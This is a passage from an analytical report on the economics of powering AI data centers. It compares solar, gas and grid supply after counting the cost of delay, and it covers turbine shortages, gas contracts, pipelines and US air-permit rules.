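| System | Build time | Levelized cost | Speed-adjusted cost |
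|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries, AC | 2 years | 374 | 819 |
| Solar and batteries, DC | 2 years | 288 | 731 |
| Gas turbines | 4 years | 173 | 1,260 |
| Gas turbines, faster build | 2 years | 162 | 651 |

The $731 per MWh figure spreads the value of the lost computing over all the electricity the site later uses, so it is not a price that would appear on a power bill. The count of lost computing starts when the project does, so even the fastest system has two years of it. Those two years are common to every system and hardly affect the ranking.

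### Which source comes out cheapest

Without the cost of delay, the grid is generally the cheapest of the four options. With that cost included, DC solar with batteries is cheapest in 85 percent of locations and the grid in the other 15 percent. Gas turbines are cheapest almost nowhere, because they take about as long as a grid connection and places with cheap gas tend to have cheap grid power too.

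Grid supply compares best where the wait for a connection is short. It is the better option in Maine, which has the country's fastest connections and little sun. Upstate New York has similarly poor sun but a longer queue, so solar is the better option there. In Georgia and East Texas, the grid is the better option with a three-year wait and industrial prices below $60 per MWh.

If gas plants took three years instead of four, the results would change a great deal:

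| Cheapest source after counting delay | Gas takes 4 years | Gas takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| DC solar with batteries | 85% | 55% |
| Gas turbines | Almost none | 35% |
| Grid | 15% | 9% |

Gas would then win in much of the upper Midwest, the Appalachians and the Pacific Northwest, where solar is weak.

These percentages are shares of land area, so an empty stretch of Nevada counts as much as an equal area of Northern Virginia, which has far more data centers. The model therefore does not show that solar would be the best choice for 85 percent of projects.

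The ranking depends much more on build time than on the price of power. In the Colorado example, each extra year of construction adds roughly $270 to $350 per MWh to the speed-adjusted cost. Misjudging a build time by six months therefore changes that cost as much as misjudging the price of power by $135 to $175 per MWh.

The model's weakest input is the length of the wait for a grid connection, which is based on queue data for power plants. For a data center that got partial service after 18 months, the grid would be much more attractive than it is in the model. The model also leaves out the cost of network upgrades. This omission favors the grid, but even $20 per MWh for upgrades would matter less than one month of delay.

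### Plant size and reliability

Off-grid gas power gets cheaper with size, as described earlier. In eastern Colorado, with gas at $7.70 per MMBtu, the levelized cost before counting delay is:

| Site | Peak load | Cost of off-grid gas power, $ per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Small site | 10–20 MW | 250–300 |
| 24,000 GPUs | About 31 MW | 208 |
| 100,000 GPUs | About 131 MW | 173 |
| 500,000 GPUs | About 655 MW | 143 |

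The small sites use aeroderivative turbines, while the largest can use big, efficient ones. Gas and DC solar cost the same at around 30 MW. These gas costs include a full set of diesel generators and the losses inside the building, which is partly why they exceed the $132 per MWh calculated earlier for engines at the same gas price.

The value of computing also affects how much it is worth paying for reliability. One MWh runs about 1,000 H100s for an hour, including their cooling, which supports about $2,400 of computing. Raising uptime from 90 to 99 percent adds 9 percentage points of computing time, worth about $216 for each MWh the data center would use at full operation. Newkirk and colleagues estimate the value at about $200.

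Raising uptime from 99 to 99.9 percent is worth only about a tenth as much as the previous step, up to 99 percent. In tests of DC solar in each US climate zone, reaching 99 percent was worth the cost everywhere except Seattle, but going on to 99.9 percent wasn't worth it anywhere.

Microsoft relies on a strong utility supply at its Fairwater site in Atlanta and leaves out on-site generators and uninterruptible power supplies for the GPUs, according to Holbrook and colleagues.

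Poor reliability can cost more than expensive power. If an on-site plant kept the 100,000 GPUs running only 90 percent of the time instead of 99 percent, the owner would lose about $190 million of computing a year, more than three times the cost of the $50 premium. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that investors lack insight into how reliable off-grid sites are and could decline to finance them. Without financing, a project would lose its head start.

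### Why most developers choose gas

In the model, solar with batteries is the best choice across most of the country, but developers have ordered tens of gigawatts of gas equipment. The most likely explanation is that the model omits reciprocating engines and fuel cells, which many developers are buying, and assumes that every gas plant waits three years for a turbine. Pandey and colleagues give delivery times of 15 to 24 months for engines, and crews can install fuel cells and some small engines within weeks of delivery.

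In Colorado, gas turbines that started in two years would have a speed-adjusted cost of $651 per MWh, compared with $731 for DC solar. When two sources are equally fast, the lost computing is about the same, so the source with cheaper power costs less overall. An engine plant that opened in two years would have the same advantage, which would be larger wherever gas cost less than $7.70.

The two-year build time for solar deserves as much scrutiny as the four years for gas. It comes from a 2024 study of off-grid solar by a team that includes an executive at Scale Microgrids, a company that stands to gain if the idea spreads. *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, a trade magazine article by the same team (Baranko, McWalter and colleagues), calls these systems technically feasible today.

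Newkirk and colleagues checked the figure with an independent expert, who gave a range of 16 to 24 months for a large solar and battery project. But the researchers assume that developers can acquire land without delay. If solar took three years, its speed-adjusted cost in Colorado would rise to about $1,000 per MWh, which is lower than for a gas plant that takes four years but far higher than for one that takes two.

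#### Solar and batteries at full scale

An off-grid solar site needs panel and battery capacity far above its peak load. One design for southern California uses 447 MW of panels and 264 MW of four-hour batteries to serve a peak load of 65 MW. At 4.17 acres per MW, the panels take up about 1,900 acres. A site with a peak load of 1 GW built the same way would cover about 45 square miles, roughly twice the area of Manhattan.

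The cost of off-grid solar power depends less on annual sunshine than on the longest run of cloudy days, because the batteries have to last through it. Power costs $210 per MWh at a site in dry western Colorado and $610 at one in foggy northern California, though both get the same amount of sun over a year. Across the country, the cost ranges from $150 to $1,100 per MWh.

Sites would need far fewer batteries if another source supplied power on those few days. Reinhardt (2025), in *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI*, describes sites that get 90 percent of their power from solar and 10 percent from gas. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) proposes using hydrogen stored in underground salt caverns instead.

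Such sites have little operating history. In August 2025 Reinhardt, whose company works on software for them, knew of no data center running this way and called the approach unproven. The closest working example is a small site in Sparks, Nevada, that Crusoe, a data center developer, runs with the battery recycler Redwood Materials. It has 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used electric vehicle batteries. Crusoe reported 99.2 percent availability over seven months, but the site has grid power as backup.

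DC equipment adds a further risk because some of the devices that would protect a large site against short circuits are not yet on the market, and most electricians and engineers have trained on AC systems. A developer with billions of dollars of chips on order has good reason to prefer a gas plant that contractors already know how to build.

### What would make delay cheaper

Delay costs more when computing is worth more. In half of US locations, grid supply would be more economical than DC solar if a GPU-hour were worth less than $1.61. That threshold is below $1 in the sunniest regions and above $4 in the cloudiest.

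Recent prices fall on both sides of the $2.40 assumption. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks posted prices at 75 providers. For chips released from 2020 through 2023, which include the H100 and several cheaper models, the median in November 2026 was $1.60. The median for the newest chips had risen from $2.12 to $5.45 in two years. Prices can also change quickly. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that the rent for an Nvidia B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks in spring 2026.

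GPU rents can double in six weeks, so they could also halve, while a gas plant may take ten years to pay off. If rent fell to $1.00 per GPU-hour, a power premium of $50 per MWh would still be affordable, at less than 7 percent of an H100's rent. The danger is that the owner takes on a large fixed cost to start early and rents then fall.

Even where gas is expensive, as in Europe, a developer facing a long wait for the grid could still profit from on-site gas. In the earlier calculations, an engine plant produced power for $194 per MWh with gas at $15 per MMBtu, and for $321 with gas at $30, which is close to Europe's October 2026 peak. The whole power bill would be 25 or 42 cents per GPU-hour, which is 11 or 18 percent of the $2.40 rent. Solar with batteries would be a much weaker option in northern Europe because the winters are dark.

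Finally, having power early is useful only if everything else is ready. Newkirk and colleagues note that their ranking can change if the chips arrive after the fastest power source is running. Suppose a solar site could have power in two years, an engine plant in two and a half and a grid site in four, but the chips take three years to arrive. The solar and engine sites would both open after three years, so solar's six-month lead would be worth nothing. Both would open one year before the grid site, instead of two years for solar and one and a half for engines. The same applies if the building, cooling system or network is late.

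## Turbine shortages, delivery times and equipment prices

A developer who reserves a large gas turbine from GE Vernova today may not receive it until 2032. Engines take one to two years and fuel cells a few months, so the shortage is mainly of turbines. It raises the cost of both on-site and grid power. The recent rise in plant prices adds about $19 per MWh to the cost of an off-grid combined-cycle plant over 20 years, and about $14 per MWh for a similar plant that a utility builds for the grid. A customer on an existing utility rate pays little of that increase at first, so for now the shortage widens the cost gap between on-site and grid power.

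### Delivery times by machine

A turbine's delivery time doesn't include the work on site. A developer can prepare the site while the factory builds the turbine, but can't assemble the plant until the turbine arrives.

| Machine | Factory wait | Installation | Power after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large turbine in a combined-cycle plant | 5 to 6 years for a 2032 slot at GE Vernova | About 2 years | 7 to 8 years |
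| Aeroderivative turbine | About 3 years (Newkirk and colleagues' assumption for all turbines) | Up to 1 year | 3 to 4 years |
| Reciprocating engine | 15 to 24 months (Pandey and colleagues) | Weeks for some small engines; longer for medium-speed engines, which need heavy foundations | About 1.5 to 2.5 years |
| Fuel cell | 3 to 4 months for 50 to 100 MW, by Bloom's advertised times | Weeks | Less than a year |

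The first row shows the wait for a new order at one manufacturer. A developer might find an earlier delivery slot with another manufacturer or buy a slot from a company that no longer needs it. The figures in the fuel cell row come from the seller and apply to fairly small orders. Supplying Oracle's 2.45 GW Project Jupiter would take more than a year of Bloom's production, even at the 2 GW a year that Bloom said in 2025 it would reach by the end of 2026.

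These waits change how the speed-adjusted results in the previous section apply to a plant ordered now. Newkirk and colleagues assumed a gas plant takes four years, which is too short for a large turbine at the back of GE Vernova's order queue and too long for engines.

### GE Vernova's order book

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. GE Vernova reports its firm orders together with slot reservations, which are deposits that hold a future place on the production line. The total nearly doubled in a year, from 62 GW in the third quarter of 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025) to 122 GW in October 2026, according to *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026).

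| End of quarter | Orders and reservations, GW | Change, GW |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 55 | |
| September 2025 | 62 | +7 |
| December 2025 | 83 | +21 |
| March 2026 | 100 | +17 |
| June 2026 | 116 | +16 |
| September 2026 | 122 | +6 |

GE Vernova's existing turbine orders would last until the middle of 2031 if it expands production as planned. GE Vernova (2026) expected to reach an annual rate of 20 GW in the third quarter of 2026, and it shipped 5 GW that quarter, which matches that rate. It plans to make 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If output in 2029 is halfway between those two figures, the company will ship about 106 GW more by the end of 2030, leaving 16 GW of the orders to fill in 2031. If output stayed at 20 GW a year, the same orders would last until late 2032.

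That estimate is consistent with the slots the company is selling. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported that in July the company was taking reservations for 2031. By October it had sold several slots for 2032.

GE Vernova's new business has slowed, however. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) puts new agreements at 52 GW in the first nine months of 2026, including 11 GW in the third quarter. That implies an average of about 20 GW in each of the first two quarters. Chief executive Scott Strazik acknowledged the slowdown to investors, according to Martucci's *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* (2026).

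Orders may have slowed because demand is cooling, or because buyers are less willing to commit when the next free slot is five years away. Prices were still rising, which supports the second explanation. Even in the slow quarter, GE Vernova signed more than twice as much capacity as it shipped, so the queue kept growing. The company expects to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year. That would require signing about 13 GW in the fourth quarter while shipping another 5 GW.

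An order book also overstates how many plants will open. A reservation is cheaper to abandon than a firm order, and some holders don't have a finalized project. If many dropped out, slots would become available years earlier than calculated.

### Why manufacturers can't expand quickly

The hardest parts to make are the blades just behind the combustion chamber. The gas there is hotter than the melting point of the metal, so each blade has narrow internal channels that carry cooling air. A foundry makes a wax copy of the blade around a ceramic core, coats it in ceramic, melts out the wax and pours in a nickel alloy. For blades in the hottest positions, the foundry cools the metal very slowly from one end so that the whole blade solidifies as a single crystal, with no internal boundaries where cracks could start. Finally, it dissolves the core from every blade, which leaves the cooling channels.

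Few companies can cast turbine blades reliably at scale. The best known, Precision Castparts and Howmet Aerospace, are both American and also supply jet engine makers. New power turbines therefore compete for casting capacity with jet engines and with older turbines that need replacement blades. A new casting line takes years to build, and the turbine maker has to test its blades before installing them in a machine that will run for decades.

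Manufacturers also remember that orders fell after the last two booms. US developers ordered many gas plants around 2000, then stopped when power prices fell and several developers ran into financial trouble. Demand fell again after 2016 as utilities bought more wind and solar power. In late 2017 General Electric announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business, and Siemens announced about 6,900, mostly in its power equipment divisions. A factory that opens in 2030 needs customers well into the 2040s, and AI companies have not promised to keep buying for that long.

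Even so, all the large manufacturers are expanding. GE Vernova plans to raise production to 50 percent above its current rate by 2030. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries said in 2025 that it would double its turbine capacity, and in spring 2026 it was upgrading its production to meet demand from data centers, ServerNews reports. Caterpillar, which makes piston engines and owns the industrial turbine maker Solar Turbines, plans to double its capacity for large engines by 2030.

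Most of this new capacity will arrive too late for data centers planned to open in 2027 or 2028. It could also arrive just as demand falls. Used turbines would then be cheap, and owners of bridge power would resell theirs for less than they had counted on.

Manufacturers have little financial reason to hurry. Siemens Energy made a record profit of €4.1 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 (Dobler, 2026, *Siemens Energy verdient im Rekordjahr 4,1 Milliarden Euro*). Its profit margin before special items more than doubled, to 12.4 percent, and it will buy back up to another €9 billion of its own shares (Windkraft-Journal, 2026, *Alle Finanzziele erreicht*). GE Vernova returned $3.9 billion to shareholders in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

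Both companies also sell grid equipment and wind turbines, so these totals don't isolate the profit on gas turbines. The closest figure is the margin before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization in GE Vernova's power segment, which also includes hydroelectric and nuclear equipment. It rose by eight percentage points in a year, to 21.4 percent. Prices have evidently risen faster than manufacturing costs, so they could fall if competitors or new factories increase supply enough to meet demand.

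### How far prices have risen

Strazik expects GE Vernova's gas orders in 2026 to cost about 50 percent more per kW than those in 2025. Orders in the third quarter cost over 20 percent more than those in the last quarter of 2025. The two figures are consistent if prices had already risen considerably by the end of 2025.

Part of the increase came from customers ordering more aeroderivatives in the third quarter, which raised the average price per kW. The company expects a lower average in the fourth quarter because more of the orders will be for 50 Hz machines. Grids in Europe and much of Asia run at 50 Hz, while North American grids run at 60 Hz, and manufacturers design each large turbine for one or the other. So a buyer in Europe may see an increase smaller than 50 percent.

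BloombergNEF found that the cost of building an entire combined-cycle plant also rose, by 66 percent in two years, to $2,157 per kW. That implies an increase of about $860 from a starting price of about $1,300. If the gas turbine made up a quarter of the original price, or $325 per kW, a 50 percent rise in the turbine's price would add only about $160. Most of the increase must then come from the rest of the plant, such as the steam equipment, transformers and construction labor.

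The costs of most finished plants do not reflect the latest turbine prices. A turbine ordered in 2026 ships years later, so the recent price increase will raise the cost of plants that open around 2030 but has largely not affected plants opening now.

### The resale of delivery slots

When a factory has sold its next five years of output, companies that reserved turbines before the boom can sell their places in line to developers who can't wait. In one such deal, the buyer paid 16 percent above the fixed price, or 46 percent above it with all costs included. One deal can't establish a market price, but it allows a rough test of whether such a markup is worth paying.

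If the fixed price was $1,000 per kW for the hardware, about what Boom Supersonic charged for its first order, the markup would be $160 to $460 per kW. With an overbuild of 1.35 and the same financing as in the earlier engine example, the markup would add $4.50 to $13 per MWh over ten years. The upper figure is a large part of the cost difference between on-site and grid power in many published comparisons.

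But at cloud rental rates of $10 million to $12 million per MW a year, a site would earn back the full 46 percent markup in about a month, even after allowing for cooling and spare turbines. A developer that has already paid for its chips would therefore gain from any turbine slot that let the site open more than about a month earlier.

If an AI company buys a turbine delivery slot from a utility, its data center opens sooner, but the utility's plant opens later or not at all, because the resale adds no turbines. Resales therefore shift the shortage to the buyers who can least afford to bid, often those planning to supply the grid.

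### What buyers choose instead

**Engines** avoid the turbine-blade bottleneck because they use pistons, and their large iron castings, crankshafts and turbochargers mostly come from other suppliers. This helps explain why engines account for about a third of planned off-grid data centers, although utilities rarely choose them for plants of several hundred megawatts in normal times.

Engines can replace turbines, but their supply is also limited. A gigawatt campus needs about 235 engines of 4.25 MW each, before spares, and a few campuses of that size can fill a factory's order book. Pandey and colleagues give engines and aeroderivative turbines the same price range per kW. If developers treat the two as interchangeable, higher turbine prices also let engine makers charge more.

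**Refurbished jet engines** avoid much of the casting work that new turbines require, though worn blades still need repair or replacement. ProEnergy, a company in Missouri, rebuilds engine cores from retired Boeing 747s as generators of about 48 MW. Supply depends on how many suitable aircraft airlines retire, so these generators can help individual projects but can't close a gap of tens of gigawatts.

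**Rented mobile turbines** arrive on trailers and need little construction. Oil and gas companies used many of them before data centers did. Rental suits bridge power because the customer returns the turbine once the grid connection is ready, and the rental company bears the risk of a low resale price. But rental companies buy from the same factories as other customers, so their fleets can grow only as fast as those factories deliver.

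New suppliers have also won orders. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility, previously a minor supplier of large turbines, has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of US gas turbine orders, ServerNews reports. Boom Supersonic is selling turbines derived from the engine it is developing for a supersonic airliner. New designs have shorter queues but lack a long operating record. Spare units of the same model offer little protection against an unknown fault in that model, because every unit at the site may share it.

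In late 2025, Strazik told investors that buyers rushing to get power would favor aeroderivative turbines in the short term but return to large turbines in the 2030s because those are cheaper to own and run. According to Utility Dive, he said mobile generators and fuel cells cost more per MW and have higher fuel costs, but he saw a long-term role for small units as backup in place of diesel generators.

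Strazik has a commercial interest in this forecast because his company sells turbines, and the earlier calculations support only part of it. Fuel cells cost more to buy but use about as little gas as a combined-cycle plant. At US gas prices, large turbines cost less than engines over 20 years only at sites with other backup. The forecast is most plausible for sites that will have a strong grid connection by the time the turbines arrive.

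### Who pays for the shortage

Utilities and data centers are buying turbines from the same factories. GE Vernova has about 100 gas customers in 25 countries. Roughly 80 percent are traditional buyers such as utilities, and 20 percent are buying for data centers. These are shares of customers, so the 122 GW may be divided differently between the two groups. Some of the utilities are buying turbines because data centers have asked them for power.

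The next table converts the increase of about $860 per kW reported by BloombergNEF into a cost per MWh, using a 9 percent cost of capital and a load factor of 0.85. The calculation uses an overbuild factor of 1.5 for the off-grid plant and PJM's reserve margin of 14.7 percent for the utility's plant.

| Buyer | Years to recover the cost | Added cost, $ per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Off-grid combined-cycle plant | 10 | 27 |
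| Off-grid combined-cycle plant | 20 | 19 |
| New combined-cycle plant for the grid | 20 | 14 |
| Customer on an existing utility rate | | Little at first |

Higher equipment prices raise costs more for an off-grid owner than for a utility, because the owner's spare units also cost more and a private owner often wants the money back sooner. The increase widens the off-grid premium by only about $5 per MWh over 20 years compared with new grid supply, but by nearly the full $19 compared with an existing utility rate, because the utility paid for most of its plants before prices rose. The utility's advantage will shrink as it adds new plants, or vanish sooner if regulators make large customers pay for the plants built to serve them.

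An engine plant is exposed only to engine prices. Each increase of $100 per kW adds about $2.90 per MWh to the cost of its power, assuming the expense is spread over ten years and the plant is built with 1.4 times the capacity it needs.

The shortage also raises grid prices by limiting how many plants can open. PJM expects demand to grow by 32 GW by 2030, which is more than GE Vernova currently produces worldwide in a year and a half. New turbines can take years to come online even when capacity prices are high, and existing plants collect those prices in the meantime. Turbine supply is only one cause of PJM's high auction prices, alongside demand forecasts and slow grid connections, and nobody has measured how much it contributes.

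The turbine shortage slows new grid supply more than on-site supply. A data center can switch to engines or fuel cells and open within about two years, because it earns enough from computing to cover the extra cost. A utility has to justify its spending to regulators and usually wants a plant that will be cheap to run for 30 years, so it is more likely to wait for a large turbine. This gives developers another reason to generate their own power, even as the equipment gets more expensive.

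Avoiding the turbine shortage costs more in Europe and Asia than in the US. Manufacturers sell worldwide, so buyers there join the same queues, but at their gas prices, power from engines costs more than power from a combined-cycle plant, whereas in the US it costs less. A US developer who uses engines may therefore pay nothing extra, while one in Germany or Japan pays more for every MWh until a large turbine becomes available.

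## Gas contracts, pipelines and air permits

A developer who has ordered generating equipment still needs a gas supply and an air permit. At recent US construction costs, capacity on an expanded pipeline costs roughly $3 to $6 per MWh for an engine plant. Permit fees are small, but approval takes from a few weeks to more than a year. On-site gas generation also affects other people by raising gas prices and adding pollution.

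### What a gas buyer signs

A large gas user typically needs a supply contract with a producer or marketer and a transport contract with a pipeline company. Some sellers combine the two. The pipeline operator Energy Transfer agreed to provide CloudBurst, a developer in Central Texas, with up to 450,000 MMBtu of gas a day for at least ten years, according to Argus Media's *Energy Transfer to supply gas to planned data center* (2025).

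Transport can be firm or interruptible. With firm transport, the buyer reserves pipeline capacity and pays for it every month, even when the capacity goes unused. With interruptible transport, the buyer pays only for the gas it moves, but the pipeline company can cut deliveries when the line is full, which tends to happen on cold days, when homes need heat. An off-grid site therefore needs firm transport or a second fuel.

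A firm contract, as Holbrook and colleagues describe it, sets these terms:

- **Maximum daily quantity.** A gigawatt of engines at full output burns about 200 million cubic feet a day.
- **Receipt and delivery points.** The reservation covers only the route between them.
- **Minimum delivery pressure, where the parties agree on one.** Turbines need gas at high pressure, so if the pipeline delivers it at a lower one, the owner has to buy compressors, including spares.

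Firm transport doesn't protect a site from frozen wells or a broken pipe. A second pipeline, a tank of liquefied gas or generators that can also burn oil would help, but each costs extra. Operators can also store extra gas in a pipeline by raising the pressure. The pipeline company Williams is using this method to replace diesel backup at a large data center in the Northeast. DiChristopher and Staines (2026) report that the 13-year contract covers 164 million cubic feet a day and that the project will cost about $50 million.

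### Pipeline branches and their cost

Two recent pipeline expansions give a rough price for firm capacity. National Fuel Gas is spending $93 million to add 94,000 MMBtu a day in Pennsylvania, and TC Energy is spending $1.5 billion to add 800 million cubic feet a day to its Columbia system. Recovering those investments over 20 years at 9 percent would cost about 30 and 55 cents a day, respectively, per MMBtu of daily capacity. For engines with a load factor of 0.85, that is $3 to $5.50 per MWh, excluding the pipeline's operating costs. The $4 gas price in the earlier calculations already allows for this cost.

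A site may also need its own pipeline branch, called a lateral. The developer of a campus in Sweetwater, Texas, budgets $120 million for a 31-mile extension. Spread over ten years, that would add $2.50 per MWh at a site with a peak load of 1,000 MW, but about $12.50 per MWh at a 200 MW site. Smaller sites therefore have to be close to an existing line.

Construction time depends on who has to approve the route. A pipeline within Texas needs only approval from the state's Railroad Commission and federal permits for any water crossings. But a developer building a purely private line can't force landowners to sell access, so it has to change the route if one refuses. Interstate lines need approval from FERC. A 13-mile branch in Louisiana that will supply a utility's plants for a Meta campus should take 19 months from federal filing to first service. The line to Project Jupiter in New Mexico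 missed its contractual date in August 2026, and Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027.

Suppliers can truck in compressed gas until the pipeline opens. A trailer carries roughly 400,000 cubic feet, so 200 MW of engines would need about 100 loads a day.

Firm transport can also give the owner of bridge power a reason to keep running it after the grid connection arrives. An owner who reserves pipeline capacity for 20 years and connects to the grid in year five still owes the monthly charge. Stopping the engines would then save only the cost of the gas itself, so the cost of running them falls from $46 per MWh to between $41 and $43, below the average wholesale price of $45 in the PJM example. This reason disappears if another buyer will take over the reservation at full price.

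### Fixing the gas price

Many gas contracts follow a published price at a trading hub, which changes daily or monthly. The 200 MW engine site burns about 12.7 million MMBtu a year, so a rise of $1 per MMBtu would add about $12.7 million to its annual fuel bill.

The owner can fix the price of gas by agreeing on one with the seller or by signing a swap with a bank. Suppose the swap price is $3.50. If gas at Henry Hub rises to $6, the owner pays $6 for the gas and the bank pays the owner $2.50. If gas falls to $2, the owner pays $2 for the gas and pays the bank $1.50. The net price is $3.50 either way.

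Some risks remain:

- **Location.** The local price can rise while the Henry Hub price stays the same. West Texas gas is often very cheap because the wells produce more than the pipelines can carry away, and new pipelines would shrink that discount.
- **Volume.** The swap covers a fixed amount of gas. If the data center opens a year late and prices have fallen, the owner still has to pay the bank.
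- **Time.** Few traders will fix a price many years ahead, so the owner of a plant with a ten-year life may be able to hedge only the early years.

Gas could be expensive in the later years. Rhodium Group, a research firm, warns that cheap US gas is "not a sure thing" because of liquefied gas exports and armed conflicts. Hedging against gas prices matters more in Europe and Asia, where fuel is most of the cost of on-site power.

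### What contracted gas reveals about a project

Nexus Hubbard is a planned off-grid campus in Central Texas. Energy Transfer has agreed to deliver 150 million cubic feet of gas a day to it from the end of 2026. The following steps convert that volume into electricity:

1. A cubic foot of pipeline gas contains about 1,020 Btu, so the daily volume contains 153,000 MMBtu.
2. Dividing by 24 gives 6,375 MMBtu an hour.
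3. Engines with a heat rate of 8,500 Btu per kWh use 8.5 MMBtu per MWh. Dividing 6,375 by 8.5 gives **750 MW**.

The campus's application for an air permit covers 5,230 MW, about seven times what the gas can supply. Even if the fleet's capacity is 1.4 times peak load to allow for spare machines, it would serve a peak of about 3,700 MW, which is still five times what the gas can supply. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that either more gas contracts are coming or the developer applied for the permit as a hedge before arranging the fuel.

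Other evidence supports the first phase. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists a $400 million building due to be finished in October 2027, and Baxtel's *Nexus*, a directory entry for the site, reports that construction has begun. The rest of the campus is better understood as an option to expand.

The same conversion gives different results elsewhere. The table uses 8,500 Btu per kWh for engines or similar machines and 6,500 for fuel cells.

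| Project | Gas, million cubic feet a day | Power that gas can supply | Planned size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexus Hubbard, Texas | 150 | 750 MW | 5,230 MW in permit application |
| Project Jade, Wyoming | 419 | 2,100 MW | 1,800 MW at first, up to 10,000 MW |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | 400 | 2,600 MW | 2,450 MW of fuel cells |
| CloudBurst, Texas | Up to about 450 | 2,200 MW | Up to 1,200 MW |

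Project Jade's gas supply, as reported by Rabobank, is enough for the first phase but not the full campus. CloudBurst has contracted for more gas than it appears to need, but the contract takes effect only if the company and its customer make a final investment decision. A signed gas contract is therefore strong evidence that a project will be built only if the buyer has to pay even when the project fails.

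A permit is weaker evidence that a plant will be built, because it can be cheap and easy to get. One Texas developer paid $900 for a permit covering 560 MW of fuel cells and received it in 26 days, without having to show a tenant, financing or gas supply. DiChristopher and Staines cite a count of 130 North American projects with planned on-site generation, totaling 186 GW of data center capacity. They expect on-site plants to serve only 22 to 32 GW by 2030, or 12 to 17 percent of that total.

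### Buying power instead of a plant

Many AI companies don't own their generators. A supplier such as VoltaGrid installs and runs the plant and sells the output under a long contract. Nebius, for example, has a ten-year agreement for 328 MW of Bloom fuel cells. The supplier guarantees capacity and uptime, and has to raise the money to build the plant. According to the law firm Sidley (2025), lenders and bondholders provided VoltaGrid with $5 billion to refinance debt and help build more than 4.3 GW by 2028. At $1,850 per kW, 4.3 GW of engines would cost about $8 billion.

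**Fuel risk** depends on who buys the gas. In a tolling contract, the customer supplies the fuel and pays the plant's owner a fee to turn it into electricity. Argus Media's *Energy Transfer to supply gas for Oracle AI* (2025) reports that VoltaGrid is deploying 2.3 GW of engines for Oracle, while Energy Transfer sells gas to Oracle itself. This looks like a tolling arrangement, in which case Oracle would bear any rise in the gas price.

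Oracle will pay VoltaGrid more than $1 billion a year for one OpenAI site in Texas, according to Energy Connects' *VoltaGrid Weighing Public Listing or Sale, Riding the AI Wave*. If that site is the Shackelford County campus, with a peak load of about 2 GW, the payment comes to at least $64 to $69 per MWh. Adding $34 for fuel gives $98 to $103, close to the $100 in the engine example. The trade magazine POWER noted that the companies did not disclose the financial terms when they announced the deal, so the match is encouraging but not conclusive.

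**Delay risk** depends on how many contracts the customer signs. Customers who sign separate contracts for the building and the power may have to pay for a plant they can't use if the building is late, or pay rent on a building without power if the plant is late. A single developer that provides both removes this problem, but usually charges more than $20 million per MW for the whole site.

**Uptime guarantees** cover only part of the loss from an outage. A 99.9 percent guarantee allows nearly nine hours without power a year. If the supplier refunds the price of the missing electricity for outages beyond that allowance, a site with 100,000 H100s would get back about $13,000 for each hour at peak load but lose $240,000 of computing. A customer that wants adequate protection has to negotiate much larger penalties or pay for spare machines.

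Holbrook and colleagues find that these contracts usually carry stronger penalties for delays and outages than utility contracts do. But they are hard to finance because lenders want a committed customer, customers want a credible opening date, and the developer can't offer that date without money for equipment deposits.

### How US air permits work

Every US air permit starts with the plant's potential to emit, which is the tons of each pollutant it would release if every machine ran at full output all year. For gas plants, the pollutants that matter most are nitrogen oxides (NOx), which form when nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine in a hot flame, and carbon monoxide. The regulator then compares these totals with a set of thresholds.

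Suppose the 280 MW of engines at the 200 MW site emit 0.10 grams of NOx per kWh after pollution controls.

1. At full output all year, 280 MW would emit 270 short tons. That exceeds the 250-ton federal threshold for a major source, even though the site's actual load would produce only about 164 tons.
2. The owner can accept an enforceable limit on running hours or fuel. Limiting the plant to an average of 200 MW reduces its potential to emit to 193 tons. Regulators call such a plant a "synthetic minor" source.
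3. The plant still exceeds 100 tons, so it also needs a Title V operating permit, which collects all its obligations in one document.

Expanding the plant later is expensive because relaxing the permit limit triggers a full review, as if the plant were new. Developers therefore have a reason to seek approval for a whole campus at the start. Splitting a campus into several small plants may not avoid this review, because the regulator can count them as one source.

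| Route | When it applies | Time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable-engine exemption | Engines on site for less than 12 months | None | Removing the engines or getting a permit later |
| Minor-source permit | Below all major-source thresholds | Usually at least 30 days for public comment; 26 days in total for one Texas standard permit | Modeling in some states; a $900 fee in the Texas case |
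| Major-source review | 250 tons; 100 for combined cycle | Up to a year after a complete application, often with a year of air monitoring first | Best available pollution controls |
| Review in polluted areas | 100 tons, falling to 10 | No published average | Strictest controls, plus offsets |
| Title V | 100 tons | Application due within a year after startup, so it need not delay opening | Monitoring, reports and fees |

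Federal equipment standards apply on every permitting route. Under a January 2026 rule, new large turbines that run most of the time must keep nitrogen oxides (NOx) to 5 parts per million. In practice, that requires selective catalytic reduction, in which ammonia reacts with NOx over a catalyst to form nitrogen and water. The exemption for portable equipment doesn't cover most turbines, and opponents are challenging Mississippi's decision to exempt xAI's turbines.

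A plant's location can matter more than its size. In areas that fail the federal ozone standard, the threshold is 100 tons around Phoenix and in Northern Virginia, 50 in Chicago and 25 in Dallas and Houston. Generators emitting 0.10 grams per kWh would reach those limits at about 104, 52 and 26 MW. A larger plant must also pay other polluters in the area to cut their emissions. In Houston, a plant emitting 193 tons would need about 250 tons of offsets, at a ratio of 1.3 to 1. At an illustrative price of $100,000 a ton, the offsets would add $2.60 per MWh over ten years.

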